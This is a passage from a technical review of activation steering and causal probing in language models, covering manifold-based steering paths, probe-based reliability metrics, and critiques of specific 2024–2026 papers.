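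Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, report a steep curve that is open to this misreading. They steered seven models from short towards long time horizons in ten steps, let each run continue, and applied a probe to the final layer. A logistic curve, which is a straight line in log-odds, fitted the probe's probability with a median *R*² of 0.99999 over 468 fits. They describe the response to edits in the deepest quarter of the network as close to a step function. But the median steepness there was 34.1 for prompts that stated the time scale, so each step added about 3.4 to the log-odds, which is enough to take the probability from 0.15 to 0.85.

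The near-perfect fit is less informative than it looks. The curve is so steep that most measured points lie close to 0 or 1, where even large departures from a straight line in log-odds would hardly change the probability. Fitting the log-odds directly would be a stricter test.

This explanation does not account for the stable regions, because Janiak and colleagues found the jump in distances and logit differences, neither of which passes through the softmax. The smooth probe curves do not contradict this finding, since a probe measures change along only one direction, whereas a distance includes change in all of them.

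Real models also have more than two possible answers. If the logit of "is" falls from 2 to −2 while that of "are" rises from −2 to 2, the probability of a third token with a constant logit of 1 goes from 27% to 58% and back to 27%. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified model that the probabilities of most individual tokens rise and then fall as steering gets stronger, even when the combined probability of all the tokens for the target concept keeps rising. They observed similar rises and falls in eleven language models. A drop in the probability of one answer is therefore poor evidence that an edit has stopped working.

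### What to record at each step

Measurements at the edited site are of little use, because a linear probe's score there changes evenly with *t* whatever the model does next. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) varied the strength of an edit meant to make models read "some" as "not all", and measured whether the edited vector had become more similar to the vector for a "not all" sentence than to the one for an "all" sentence. The edit added the difference between those two kinds of vector, so much of the increase was built in, and the measure involved no later computation. Gupta and Shenk tried reading the edited layer with its own probe as a control, but rejected it because it could not distinguish a straight path from a curved one with the same endpoints.

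Later layers are more informative. Let *x*(*t*) be the activation at some later layer and position when the researcher inserts *h*(*t*). Two numbers describe where it lies:

*s*(*t*) = (*x*(*t*) − *x*(0))·(*x*(1) − *x*(0)) / ‖*x*(1) − *x*(0)‖²

*r*(*t*) = ‖*x*(*t*) − *x*(0) − *s*(*t*)(*x*(1) − *x*(0))‖

The first is the fraction of the way it has moved from one endpoint to the other, and the second is its distance from the straight line between them. A plateau appears as a flat stretch in *s*. A large *r* means that the activation has gone somewhere unlike either endpoint, which a ratio of distances to the two endpoints can miss. For each value of *t*, the researcher should save:

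- the length of the inserted vector, since the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than either
- *s* and *r* at several later layers, at both the edited position and the final one
- the score of a validation probe at those layers, before conversion to a probability
- each answer's logit, the log-odds between the answers, and the probability left over for all other tokens

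The measurements along each path should be saved for each prompt, because averaging can hide jumps and differences in threshold. The rule for locating a threshold also needs to be fixed in advance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried using the same response level as the threshold for every direction, but some directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as others, and the least sensitive never reached that level. Fifty evenly spaced steps can only locate a jump to within about 0.02 of the path's length, so it helps to add points around any steep stretch.

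If *s* and the log-odds both rise evenly while the probability jumps, the softmax is enough to explain the jump. If *s* also jumps, the layers between the edit and the measurement have sharpened the change, but the jump may be unrelated to grammatical number. A path from "key" to "lock" provides a comparison, because both nouns are singular and the verb should stay the same. If *s* jumps there as well, the model may just be separating one noun from another.

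## Curved paths that follow the model's own activations

Some concepts come in an order, unlike singular and plural, which have nothing between them. A path from Tuesday to Friday can go through Wednesday and Thursday, but a straight line between the two activations may miss whatever the model computes for those days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight paths with curved ones that run through averages of the model's own activations.

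They wanted to know whether the arrangement of activations inside a model governs its outputs. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and short questions whose answers were days, months, letters or ages. For each kind of answer, they fitted one curve through the model's natural activations, called the activation manifold, and another through its natural output distributions, called the behaviour manifold. They then tested whether steering along the activation manifold produces outputs near the behaviour manifold, and whether searching for activations that produce such outputs leads back to the activation manifold.

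### A line and an arc from Tuesday to Friday

Language models represent the days of the week in a ring, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Suppose the ring is a circle of radius 1 with the days evenly spaced, 51.4 degrees apart. Tuesday and Friday are then 154.3 degrees apart. If an activation moves from Tuesday to Friday in a straight line, it is cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the centre at the halfway point. There, the nearest days, Wednesday and Thursday, are each 0.81 away and the farthest, Sunday, is only 1.22 away, so the activation isn't close to any day. If it moves along the circle instead, it stays at distance 1 from the centre, and at the halfway point it is 0.45 from both Wednesday and Thursday.

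The straight line passes through the directions of Wednesday and then Thursday, but only briefly. Each is the closest day in direction from the centre for about 14% of the line, compared with 33% of the arc. With 50 evenly spaced points, that is about 7 points per day on the line and 17 on the arc. Some of the abruptness of a straight path therefore comes from geometry alone.

The straight path is *h*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*A* + *tB*, as before, with *A* and *B* now the average activations for the two days. The curved path is

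*h*(*t*) = *s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *tu*₁)

Here *u*₀ and *u*₁ are the positions of the two days along the curve, and *s* maps each position to an activation. The curved path mixes the positions instead of mixing the activations directly, as the straight path does. On the circle, a position is an angle, and *s*(*u*) = (cos *u*, sin *u*).

### Fitting the two curves

The weekday task has 49 prompts, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", made from seven starting days and seven increments. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the activation manifold in four steps:

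1. Run the prompts and save the residual stream at the last token, at layer 28 of the model's 32.
2. Use PCA to keep the 64 directions along which these activations vary most.
3. Average the activations that share a correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
4. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through every average.

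The curves for weekdays and months are closed loops, and position on a loop is given by the angle in the plane of the two leading components. The curves for letters and ages are open, and the researchers supplied the order. None of these steps uses the output of an edited run, so the path is not fitted to the score later used to evaluate it.

For the behaviour manifold, they recorded the probability of each day, adding up different spellings, and put all remaining probability into one category called "other". They averaged these distributions by correct answer and took the square root of every probability. Since the probabilities sum to one, the squares of their roots do too, so each distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance between two such points, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance:

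*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖/√2

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. An ordinary spline between points on a sphere would pass through the inside, where the squared coordinates don't sum to one as probabilities must. The researchers avoided this by projecting the points onto a flat plane that touches the sphere, fitting the spline there, and projecting the curve back onto the sphere.

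The outputs for weekdays also form a ring. When the answer is Wednesday, the model puts most of the probability on Wednesday and much of the rest on Tuesday and Thursday, so the distributions for neighbouring days overlap.

Distances along the activation manifold correlated closely with distances along the behaviour manifold, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations were less predictive (0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36, respectively). On a perfect circle, straight-line distance would still have a correlation of about 0.98 with distance along the arc, so the real curves must bend more sharply or less evenly than a circle. An intervention is needed to show that one manifold affects the other, because two curves that pass through the same ages in the same order can have highly correlated distances without any causal link.

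### From activations to outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues steered between all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays, and between 50 random pairs for each of the other tasks. They inserted 50 points from each path into 16 prompts. On the curved path, probability passed from one day to the next in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens together sometimes had more probability than any single day. The plotted probabilities are averages over the 16 prompts, and averaging can hide jumps in individual prompts.

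To score a path, they compared each output *p* with the closest distribution *q* on the behaviour manifold:

*d*(*p*, *M*) = −log Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*)

and added up the result over the 50 points. A path that never left the behaviour manifold would score 0.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

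The curved path did better by a factor of 2.6 to 3.0 on every task. For scale, a point where an edit moved half of the probability onto tokens that aren't days, and left the other half in natural proportions, would score about 0.35. On weekdays, the whole straight path scored the same as three such points combined, out of 50, and the whole curved path scored the same as one. On ages, the curved path scored the same as 15 such points, so steering along the activation manifold was better than steering along the straight path but still far from natural.

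The score also doesn't depend on the order of the outputs. A path that stayed at Tuesday and then switched cleanly to Friday would score close to 0, because both distributions lie on the behaviour manifold. The evidence for ordered transitions comes from the plots instead.

The paths also differed in how much of the activation the researchers replaced, not only in shape, and this could explain some of the difference in scores. On the curved path, they replaced only the 64 leading components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. On the straight path, they replaced all 4,096 numbers.

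In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line and the spline more fairly on the same four tasks by confining both to 64 components. The scores were almost equal on weekdays (0.1014 for the line and 0.1011 for the spline). The spline was slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages. However, neither path steered the model much, so the comparison can't show whether the shape of the path matters. The target day had a probability of only 0.049 at the end of both weekday paths, and a weekday was the model's top prediction at fewer than 5% of the points on each path. It is unclear why the spline failed here after working for Wurgaft and colleagues. Oozeer and colleagues describe using the instruction-tuned version of the model and about 21 phrasings of each question, and either change might be responsible.

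*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which re-examines the weekday ring, uses an edit that avoids the mismatch. If *a* is the prompt's own activation and *c* is the average for the prompt's own day, the new activation is

*x* = *a* + *s*(*u*) − *c*

This moves the activation by the difference between two points on the ring, in the full residual stream, and keeps the ways this prompt's activation differed from the average. The experimenters can also aim at points closer to the centre of the ring or further from it. If a point halfway to the centre still led the model to answer "Wednesday", direction from the centre would matter more than the ring, and many other curves would also steer the model through the days in order.

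The spline passes exactly through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, so a curved path from Tuesday to Friday includes an activation typical of each of those days. We would expect inserting these activations to produce those days as answers. The ordered transitions therefore show that the averages control the output, but they are weaker evidence about the curve between averages. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite earlier work on the weekday ring as evidence that models do not naturally represent states between adjacent days. If so, there are no natural activations against which to check the interpolated points between Wednesday and Thursday. A path of straight segments between successive averages would be a useful comparison, because it visits the same days without the smooth curve.

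### From outputs back to activations

For the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 evenly spaced distributions along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce them. They call the resulting path a pullback because it carries the geometry of the outputs back into activation space.

The search started from the straight line between two averages. Ten adjustable vectors, joined by a spline, described the path, and an optimiser changed them to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the target distributions and the model's actual outputs. It averaged this distance over 16 prompts whose correct answer was the starting concept. The loss contains no measure of distance from the activation manifold, so the researchers could use the manifold as a separate check:

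*R*² = 1 − Σ‖*xₜ* − *nₜ*‖² / Σ‖*xₜ* − *x̄*‖²

Here *xₜ* is a point on the optimised path, *nₜ* is the nearest point on the curved path, and *x̄* is the average of the optimised points. A score of 1 means the whole optimised path lies on the curved path.

The optimised weekday paths had an average *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line the search started from. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. So the search moved the path much of the way towards the activation manifold on most tasks, but for ages it closed less than a third of the gap between the straight line's *R*² and a perfect score of 1.

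This is the more interesting half of the experiment because the search could have ended somewhere else, though its freedom to do so was limited. The optimiser could change only the 32 leading components of the natural activations and kept everything else at each prompt's own values. An unnatural route to the right outputs might well use directions along which natural activations hardly vary, such as the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but the optimiser couldn't use most of those directions. The *R*² score would also have missed some departures, because the researchers computed it only in the directions that account for 99% of the curved path's variance.

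Even within the 32 components, one prompt's output need not determine the activation. A distribution over seven days and "other" has seven free numbers, so there are at least 25 directions in which a small enough change to the activation leaves the output almost unchanged. Using 16 prompts narrows the possible activations only to the extent that the prompts' outputs respond differently to the same activation.

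For months, letters and ages, the researchers also added a small penalty to keep the length of each activation close to a mix of the two endpoints' lengths. They wanted to discourage the optimiser from "drifting into a high-norm shortcut basin", where unusually long activations might produce the target outputs without following the activation manifold. The penalty may also have raised the scores. Activations in the middle of a straight line are shorter than this mix, so the penalty pushes the path off the line into something like an arc. The weekday search still reached 0.77 without the penalty, so it is the least ambiguous of the four results.

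The experiment therefore suggests that searching for natural outputs tends to recover natural activations when the search is confined to the main directions of natural variation and starts between two averages of natural activations. It does not show that natural outputs require natural activations.

### How close the site is to the answer

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of work that the company's researchers took part in, calls the results striking because the two geometries "need not align at all". That is true in general, but some alignment is to be expected at layer 28, because only the last few layers remain and the activation at the final token already carries the answer. After the last layer, similar activations have to produce similar logits. The closer the site is to that point, the less informative a match between the two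 curves is.

Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept. Steering at an earlier layer, where the model has processed "four" and "Monday" but not yet computed "Friday", would be a harder test. So would steering a variable that the model uses but does not output. For example, steering the starting day from Monday to Tuesday should change the answer from Friday to Saturday when the increment is four, and from Wednesday to Thursday when it is two. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments change the answer directly, and they list such intermediate variables as future work. They also point out that their concepts are unusually convenient because the possible answers are the concepts themselves. A trait such as sycophancy has no list of tokens from which to build a behaviour manifold.

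In an extra experiment on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, at layer 70, the researchers grouped weekday questions by increment (1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20). The model was less certain about larger increments, and the average activations formed a series of rings arranged like a bent cylinder. Steering around a ring moved the answer through the days in order, and in the first three groups the output distribution became more spread out from one ring to the next. The activation manifold seems to encode the model's uncertainty as well as its answer, though both are properties of the output distribution.

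### A grid learned from the prompt

The order of the weekdays appears throughout the training data, and that data could have shaped the activations and the outputs separately. To avoid this, Wurgaft and colleagues used a task in which the structure exists only in the prompt. They assigned ordinary words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a sequence of 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. After enough of the sequence, the model predicts that the next word will come from a neighbouring square, and its activations form a distorted version of the grid.

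A grid needs a surface rather than a curve, so the researchers fitted a thin-plate spline, the smoothest sheet that passes through all the averages. Distances along the activation sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances along its behavioural counterpart, both for the grid and for a 9 × 9 cylinder. When straight-line distances between activations were used instead, the correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder.

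Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's predictions across the grid but barely changed their height, and steering along the other did the reverse. Straight paths again made the predictions jump. The grid results are good evidence that the match doesn't depend on associations between particular words in the training data, because nothing in that data puts "film" next to "rain" on a grid. The researchers gave the fitting procedure the true grid coordinates of every word, so the results don't show that the same method could recover an unknown structure. The averages for the grid task also came from only five prompts per path.

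### A simulated car

The last experiment used a small network that predicts video frames from Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build momentum to get out of a valley. Its encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and a decoder later in the network produces the next frame. The researchers fitted a curve through the average encoder activations at successive positions of the car, then steered the car's position from −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps.

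Frames decoded along the straight path showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its final position. Along the curved path, the car moved smoothly up the hill. These frames are real outputs of the network, so they support the claim that straight paths can lead to states with no natural counterpart, although this is a visual comparison of one pair of positions.

The numerical results for this network are much less informative. The network has no output distribution over positions, so Wurgaft and colleagues calculated one from the encoder activation *v*:

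*p_b* = softmax(−‖*v* − *μ_b*‖/0.5)

where each *μ_b* is an average activation, or a point on the activation manifold, for position *b*. Their "behaviour" is therefore a list of distances from the activation to the activation manifold's own points. The correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves would be high even if the decoder ignored the encoder completely.

The reverse test has the same problem. The optimised paths were on average 0.29 from the activation manifold, compared with 2.22 for the straight lines, and they were closer on all 30 pairs of positions. But the distribution is based on distances to 128 known points, which is enough to locate a point in 64 dimensions, at least within its neighbourhood, and the researchers chose 128 for that reason. Matching the distribution of a point on the manifold therefore amounts to finding the point itself. It would have been a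 real test if the distribution had been computed from the decoded frames, for instance by a separate program that finds the car in each image.

### Learning the geometry from outputs

The spline needs to know which prompts share an answer, and whether the answers form a loop or a line. Oozeer and colleagues try to do without this information. They start from a framework in Wurgaft and colleagues' paper that treats every steering path as a shortest path, with the cost of moving varying from place to place:

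*L* = ∫ √(*h*′(*t*)ᵀ *G* *h*′(*t*)) d*t*

The vector *h*′(*t*) is the direction and speed of the path at *t*, and the matrix *G*, called a metric, sets the cost of moving in each direction at each point. If *G* is the identity matrix everywhere, the cost is ordinary length and the shortest path is a straight line. If moving is expensive wherever natural activations are rare, the shortest path stays close to the activation manifold. *G* can also depend on the outputs:

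*G* = *J*ᵀ*J* + *εI*

where *J* gives the sensitivity of the square-root probabilities to each entry of the activation. Movement is then expensive where it changes the outputs and almost free where it doesn't. The small constant *ε* keeps the cost above zero.

Computing *J* at every point requires differentiating through the rest of the model repeatedly. Oozeer and colleagues instead train a small network to convert each activation into a short list of coordinates, so that distances between coordinates match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. They then use an optimiser to search for the shortest path of 50 points under these learned distances. The method needs the list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but it doesn't need labels for individual prompts or a choice between loops and lines.

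| Distance from natural outputs | Learned path | Better of line and spline |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.0085 | 0.1011 |
| Months | 0.0456 | 0.1116 |
| Letters | 0.0352 | 0.0232 |
| Ages | 0.5308 | 0.1882 |

The learned path stayed far closer to natural outputs than the line and the spline did on weekdays and months, but strayed further from them on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the line and the spline look natural on the larger tasks partly because they hardly change the model's output. That fits the endpoint results for ages, where the target had a probability of 0.785 at the end of the learned path and 0.138 at the end of the other two. But the learned path passed through only 14% of the ages it should have visited, compared with 95% for the spline, so it did not follow the sequence of ages very closely.

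The learned path replaces the whole activation, whereas the line and the spline in this comparison replace 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues say that this difference explains part of the learned path's advantage. It probably explains all of the advantage at the end of the path. The optimiser keeps both endpoints fixed, so the learned geometry can affect only the points in between. Any path that replaced the whole activation and ended at the same average, including a straight line, would give the target the same final probability.

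The most important missing comparison is with a straight line through the full 4,096-dimensional space, which Oozeer and colleagues list as future work. They compare their weekday paths with paths based on the exact *J* and find that corresponding points differ by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This could mean that the learned geometry is very accurate, or that neither search moved far from the straight line where both began.

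The training target is also close to the score, because the small network learns from Hellinger distances between outputs and the score is a function of the Hellinger distance between outputs and the behaviour manifold. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their spline to activations, so good outputs are a more independent result. For a geometry learned from outputs, an internal check would be more informative. It would test whether the path stays near natural activations that were not used in training.

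### Curved steering for traits

A request to make a model ruder or more power-seeking supplies two groups of examples but no sequence of averages in between. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, get a curve from the activations themselves, using a method called polynomial kernel PCA. It compares two activations *x* and *y* by

*k*(*x*, *y*) = (*x·y* + *γ*)^*p*

with *p* equal to 2 or 3. This has the same effect as listing products of two or three entries of each activation and applying PCA to the longer list. Straight lines in the new coordinates correspond to curves in the original space.

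To steer, the method converts the current activation to the new coordinates, moves it by a fixed amount in the direction from one group's average to the other's, and converts the result back. Converting there and back loses part of the original activation, so the method adds that part back. The size and direction of the resulting change depend on the activation, even when the step in the new coordinates is the same, whereas additive steering adds a fixed vector to every activation.

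Raval and colleagues compared the curved method with difference-of-averages steering in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, the curved method had the larger effect in seven of eight cases. In Llama, for example, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for difference-of-averages steering. Another language model rated open-ended answers for traits such as humour and sadness, and on these the curved method did better in three cases, equally well in one and worse in four. In Llama, it raised the rudeness score by 26.1 points out of 100, compared with 85.7 for difference-of-averages steering.

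These scores measure how much the behaviour changed, not whether the model passed through natural states. The curved method also varies the size of the edit between activations, so a larger effect could come from that variation rather than from following the shape of the data.

Raval and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that shape matters. In artificial data on spheres, the curved method's advantage grew as the spheres became smaller and so more sharply curved. On the smallest spheres, its edits strayed about a third as far from the surface as straight edits did. The researchers controlled the curvature directly, so this result shows that the method can work when the data really are curved.

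The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. They divided the length of the shortest path through the reconstructions by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates, and took ratios well above 1 as a sign of curvature. But this ratio compares lengths in two different spaces, so without a correction for scale, a large ratio does not show that the activations are curved. For example, if an autoencoder reconstructed a flat set of activations by multiplying every coordinate by five, all the ratios would be about 5.

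Dividing the curved distance by the straight distance within the same space avoids this difficulty. On the weekday circle, the ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for Tuesday and Friday, so a curved path has little benefit over short distances. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports the same pattern for paths between a model's personas. The curved and straight paths nearly coincided where the two distances were similar, but where the distances differed a lot, the straight path crossed regions with no observed personas and led to incoherent behaviour. A researcher can therefore calculate the ratio in advance to judge whether a curved path is likely to help.

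With image generators, researchers can observe intermediate states instead of interpolating them. Butt and colleagues prompted versions of the image model FLUX.1 for five ordered stages of various attributes, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. The activations for the three middle stages did not lie on the straight line between the extremes. Steering along a curve fitted to all five stages produced images closer to the ones the model generates when prompted for each stage. On a standard measure, the difference between the two sets of images was 28.6 for curved steering and 47.9 for straight steering.

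Butt and colleagues then left the later stages out of the fitting and tried to reach them by continuing along the curve. The curve came closer to the missing stages than a straight direction did. One could run a similar test with weekdays by fitting the loop without Thursday, steering from Wednesday to Friday, and checking whether the model answers "Thursday" on the way.

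## Using probes to check what an intervention changed

If steering produces the answer "Thursday", the output doesn't show what the edit did to the activation, or what else it changed besides the day. A validation probe can help show both. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses such probes to score edits on how fully they change the intended property and how little they change other properties.

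### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Suppose an edit should change "key" from singular to plural in "The key near the cabinet". The researcher gives the edited activation to a probe for the subject's number, which returns a probability for each value. Let *P̂* be these probabilities and *P*\* the ideal result, with all the probability on plural. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

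δ(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*Pᵢ* − *Qᵢ*|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Completeness is

*C* = 1 − δ(*P̂*, *P*\*)

If the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so completeness is 0.9.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changed a property it should have left alone, such as the number of "cabinet". If *Q* is the distribution from a probe for that property before the edit and *Q̂* is the distribution afterwards, then

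*S* = 1 − δ(*Q̂*, *Q*)/*m*, where *m* = max(1 − min *Q*, max *Q*)

Dividing by *m*, the largest distance from *Q* that any edit could produce, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose the probe assigns probabilities of 0.8 to singular and 0.2 to plural before the edit, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The distance is 0.2 and *m* is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

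*R* = 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.75/1.65 ≈ 0.82

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either score is low. An intervention that leaves the activation unchanged has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero.

Selectivity covers only properties that have a probe, so a patch from "The dogs near the cabinet" could score well even though it changes the subject from a key to dogs. Selectivity also counts every change as damage. If the probability that "cabinet" is singular had risen from 0.8 to 1, selectivity would again be 0.75, even though the probe's output would only have moved closer to the correct answer.

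Averaging can also mislead. Canby and colleagues calculate reliability from the average completeness and average selectivity over all prompts, so an edit that is complete but unselective on half of the prompts, and selective but incomplete on the rest, could score 0.5 without working properly on any of them. Plotting completeness and selectivity for each prompt would reveal this.

Some edits try to erase a property instead of reversing it. The ideal result is then an equal probability for each of the property's *k* values, and completeness becomes

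*C* = 1 − (*k*/(*k* − 1)) δ(*P̂*, *P*\*)

If the probe still assigns singular a probability of 0.9 after an attempt to erase grammatical number, the distance from an even split is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2.

### The scores on BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. Researchers had already used BERT in many experiments of this kind. The task was subject-verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the hidden word is "locks". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was that of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

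Canby and colleagues used 40% of the sentences to train the probes that guided the edits, 40% to train the validation probes, and 20% for testing. The two properties are correlated in ordinary text. In test sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb, that noun was plural after roughly 14% of singular subjects and nearly 30% of plural ones. A probe for one property could therefore learn to use the other. They removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data by dropping some sentences, but left it in the data for the probes that guided the edits, since researchers often can't remove it in practice.

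INLP and RLACE erase number. INLP trains a linear classifier for number, removes the direction it uses, and repeats the process on what remains. RLACE searches for a subspace whose removal makes number as hard as possible for a linear classifier to predict. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but pushes the activation to the opposite side of each classifier's boundary. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Here they change the activation so that a nonlinear probe classifies it as having the opposite number, and a constant ε limits how far each entry can move.

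These are the scores at BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability.

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverse number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverse number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Reverse number | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Reverse number | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erase number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
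| RLACE | Erase number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three gradient-based methods (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) were the most reliable at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable at layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM achieved the best balance at any layer, at layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number in a more linear form in its later layers. Linear validation probes ranked the methods in the same order at each layer as nonlinear ones did. This counts against the alternative explanation that the gradient-based edits had an advantage because the validation probes were nonlinear too, and changes that affect one nonlinear network often affect another.

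The low scores for erasing number are harder to interpret. INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and AlterRep had 1.00, although they use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without number, so natural activations give a probe no example of what an erased one should look like. The probe's output may then depend on its defaults. For example, suppose a linear probe computes *w·h* + 1.5 and an edit removes everything along *w*. The probe's score is now 1.5 on every prompt, which gives a probability of 0.82 for one value and a completeness of 0.36, even though the edit removed everything the probe could detect. Low completeness therefore doesn't show that information about number survived. A researcher could check by training a new probe on the erased activations and testing whether it recovers number.

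The selectivity scores also depend on a fairly weak probe. At the last layer, the validation probe for the subject's number was 99.4% accurate, but the one for the other noun's number was only 88.4% accurate. Always predicting "singular" would have been almost as accurate, because that noun was singular in 81.5% of the test sentences that had one. A probe whose output never changed would give every edit perfect selectivity. This probe did respond to edits, since the scores differed between methods, but it could have missed a good deal of damage.

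### Did better scores mean a bigger change in behaviour?

Canby and colleagues also measured how often BERT preferred the correct verb form after an edit at the last layer. Accuracy was 98.62% without an edit. AlterRep lowered it to close to zero for most edit strengths, so BERT nearly always chose the form with the wrong grammatical number. This is much stronger evidence that the edit controls BERT's choice than a fall to 50% would be, since random damage could cause that.

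More reliable edits generally changed the verb more often, but Canby and colleagues attribute this largely to completeness. The gradient-based edits matched AlterRep's effect on the verb only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where completeness was almost perfect and selectivity was much lower. Low selectivity needn't weaken the effect, because the right verb form doesn't depend on the number of the other noun. An edit can damage a property the task doesn't need without affecting accuracy, which is a good reason to measure selectivity separately.

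The comparison with behaviour covers only the last layer, where BERT has little left to compute except the scores for each word. The probe and the output both depend on nearly the same vector, so we expect some agreement. Edits at layer 4 would have been a better test, because the eight later layers could have discarded or altered the change.

### Raising a probe's score without changing the answer

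An edit can change what a probe detects without changing what the model uses. The simplest case is an edit just before a language model computes its logits. Let *w* be the validation probe's weights, and let *d* be the vector for "are" minus the vector for "is" in the matrix that turns activations into logits. If we ignore any final rescaling, an edit *e* changes the probe's score by *w·e* and the difference between the "are" and "is" logits by *d·e*, and these two changes can be very different sizes.

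Suppose the edit has length 4, *w* has length 2, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.9. The edit raises the probe's score by 4 × 2 × 0.9 = 7.2. If the score was −3 before the edit, it is now 4.2, and the probe's probability of plural has risen from 0.05 to 0.99. Suppose also that *d* has length 1.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the edit. If the logit difference also started at −3, it rises by only 1.2, to −1.8. Completeness is 0.99, but the model's odds still favor "is" by about 6 to 1.

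Training the validation probe on different sentences protects against quirks in the data used to train the probe that guided the edit. However, if one direction separates singular from plural especially well in natural activations, both probes may still learn it, even if the model doesn't use it.

For this reason, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a probe to guide the edit. Its method, HDMI, changes the activation in whichever direction most increases the target word's logit relative to the original word's. By default, HDMI edits the last layer, where this direction is *d* in the paper's formulation. The direction stays the same throughout the edit, so the 30 steps of size 1 are equivalent to steering with 30*d*.

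They compared HDMI with three probe-guided methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on Pythia-70M, which is much smaller. On the same collection of Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used, the scores for Llama were:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

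PGD and FGSM changed many entries of the activation to suit one probe, but had a much weaker effect on a probe trained separately. A validation probe can therefore detect some edits that fit only the probe used to guide them. Selectivity matters too, because high completeness doesn't guarantee it. In Pythia, AlterRep had a completeness of 0.995 on these sentences but a selectivity of 0.32.

A completeness of about 0.5 can also be a warning sign. An unedited activation should score close to 0, because an accurate probe gives nearly all the probability to the original value. But if an edit makes every activation look plural, and half of the edits were supposed to produce singular, average completeness will be 0.5. AlterRep scored exactly 0.5 on several Pythia tasks, including one on the gender of pronouns, where each pair of prompts supplied one edit in each direction. Reporting completeness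 separately for each direction would show whether the edits had all produced the same value.

HDMI could have achieved its high completeness without changing the model's record of the subject's number. The last layer's activation mostly has to encode the next word. In normal sentences, a plural subject comes with a plural verb, so a probe can learn to identify plural subjects from signs that the next word is "are". An edit that raises the logit of "are" would then also raise the probe's score.

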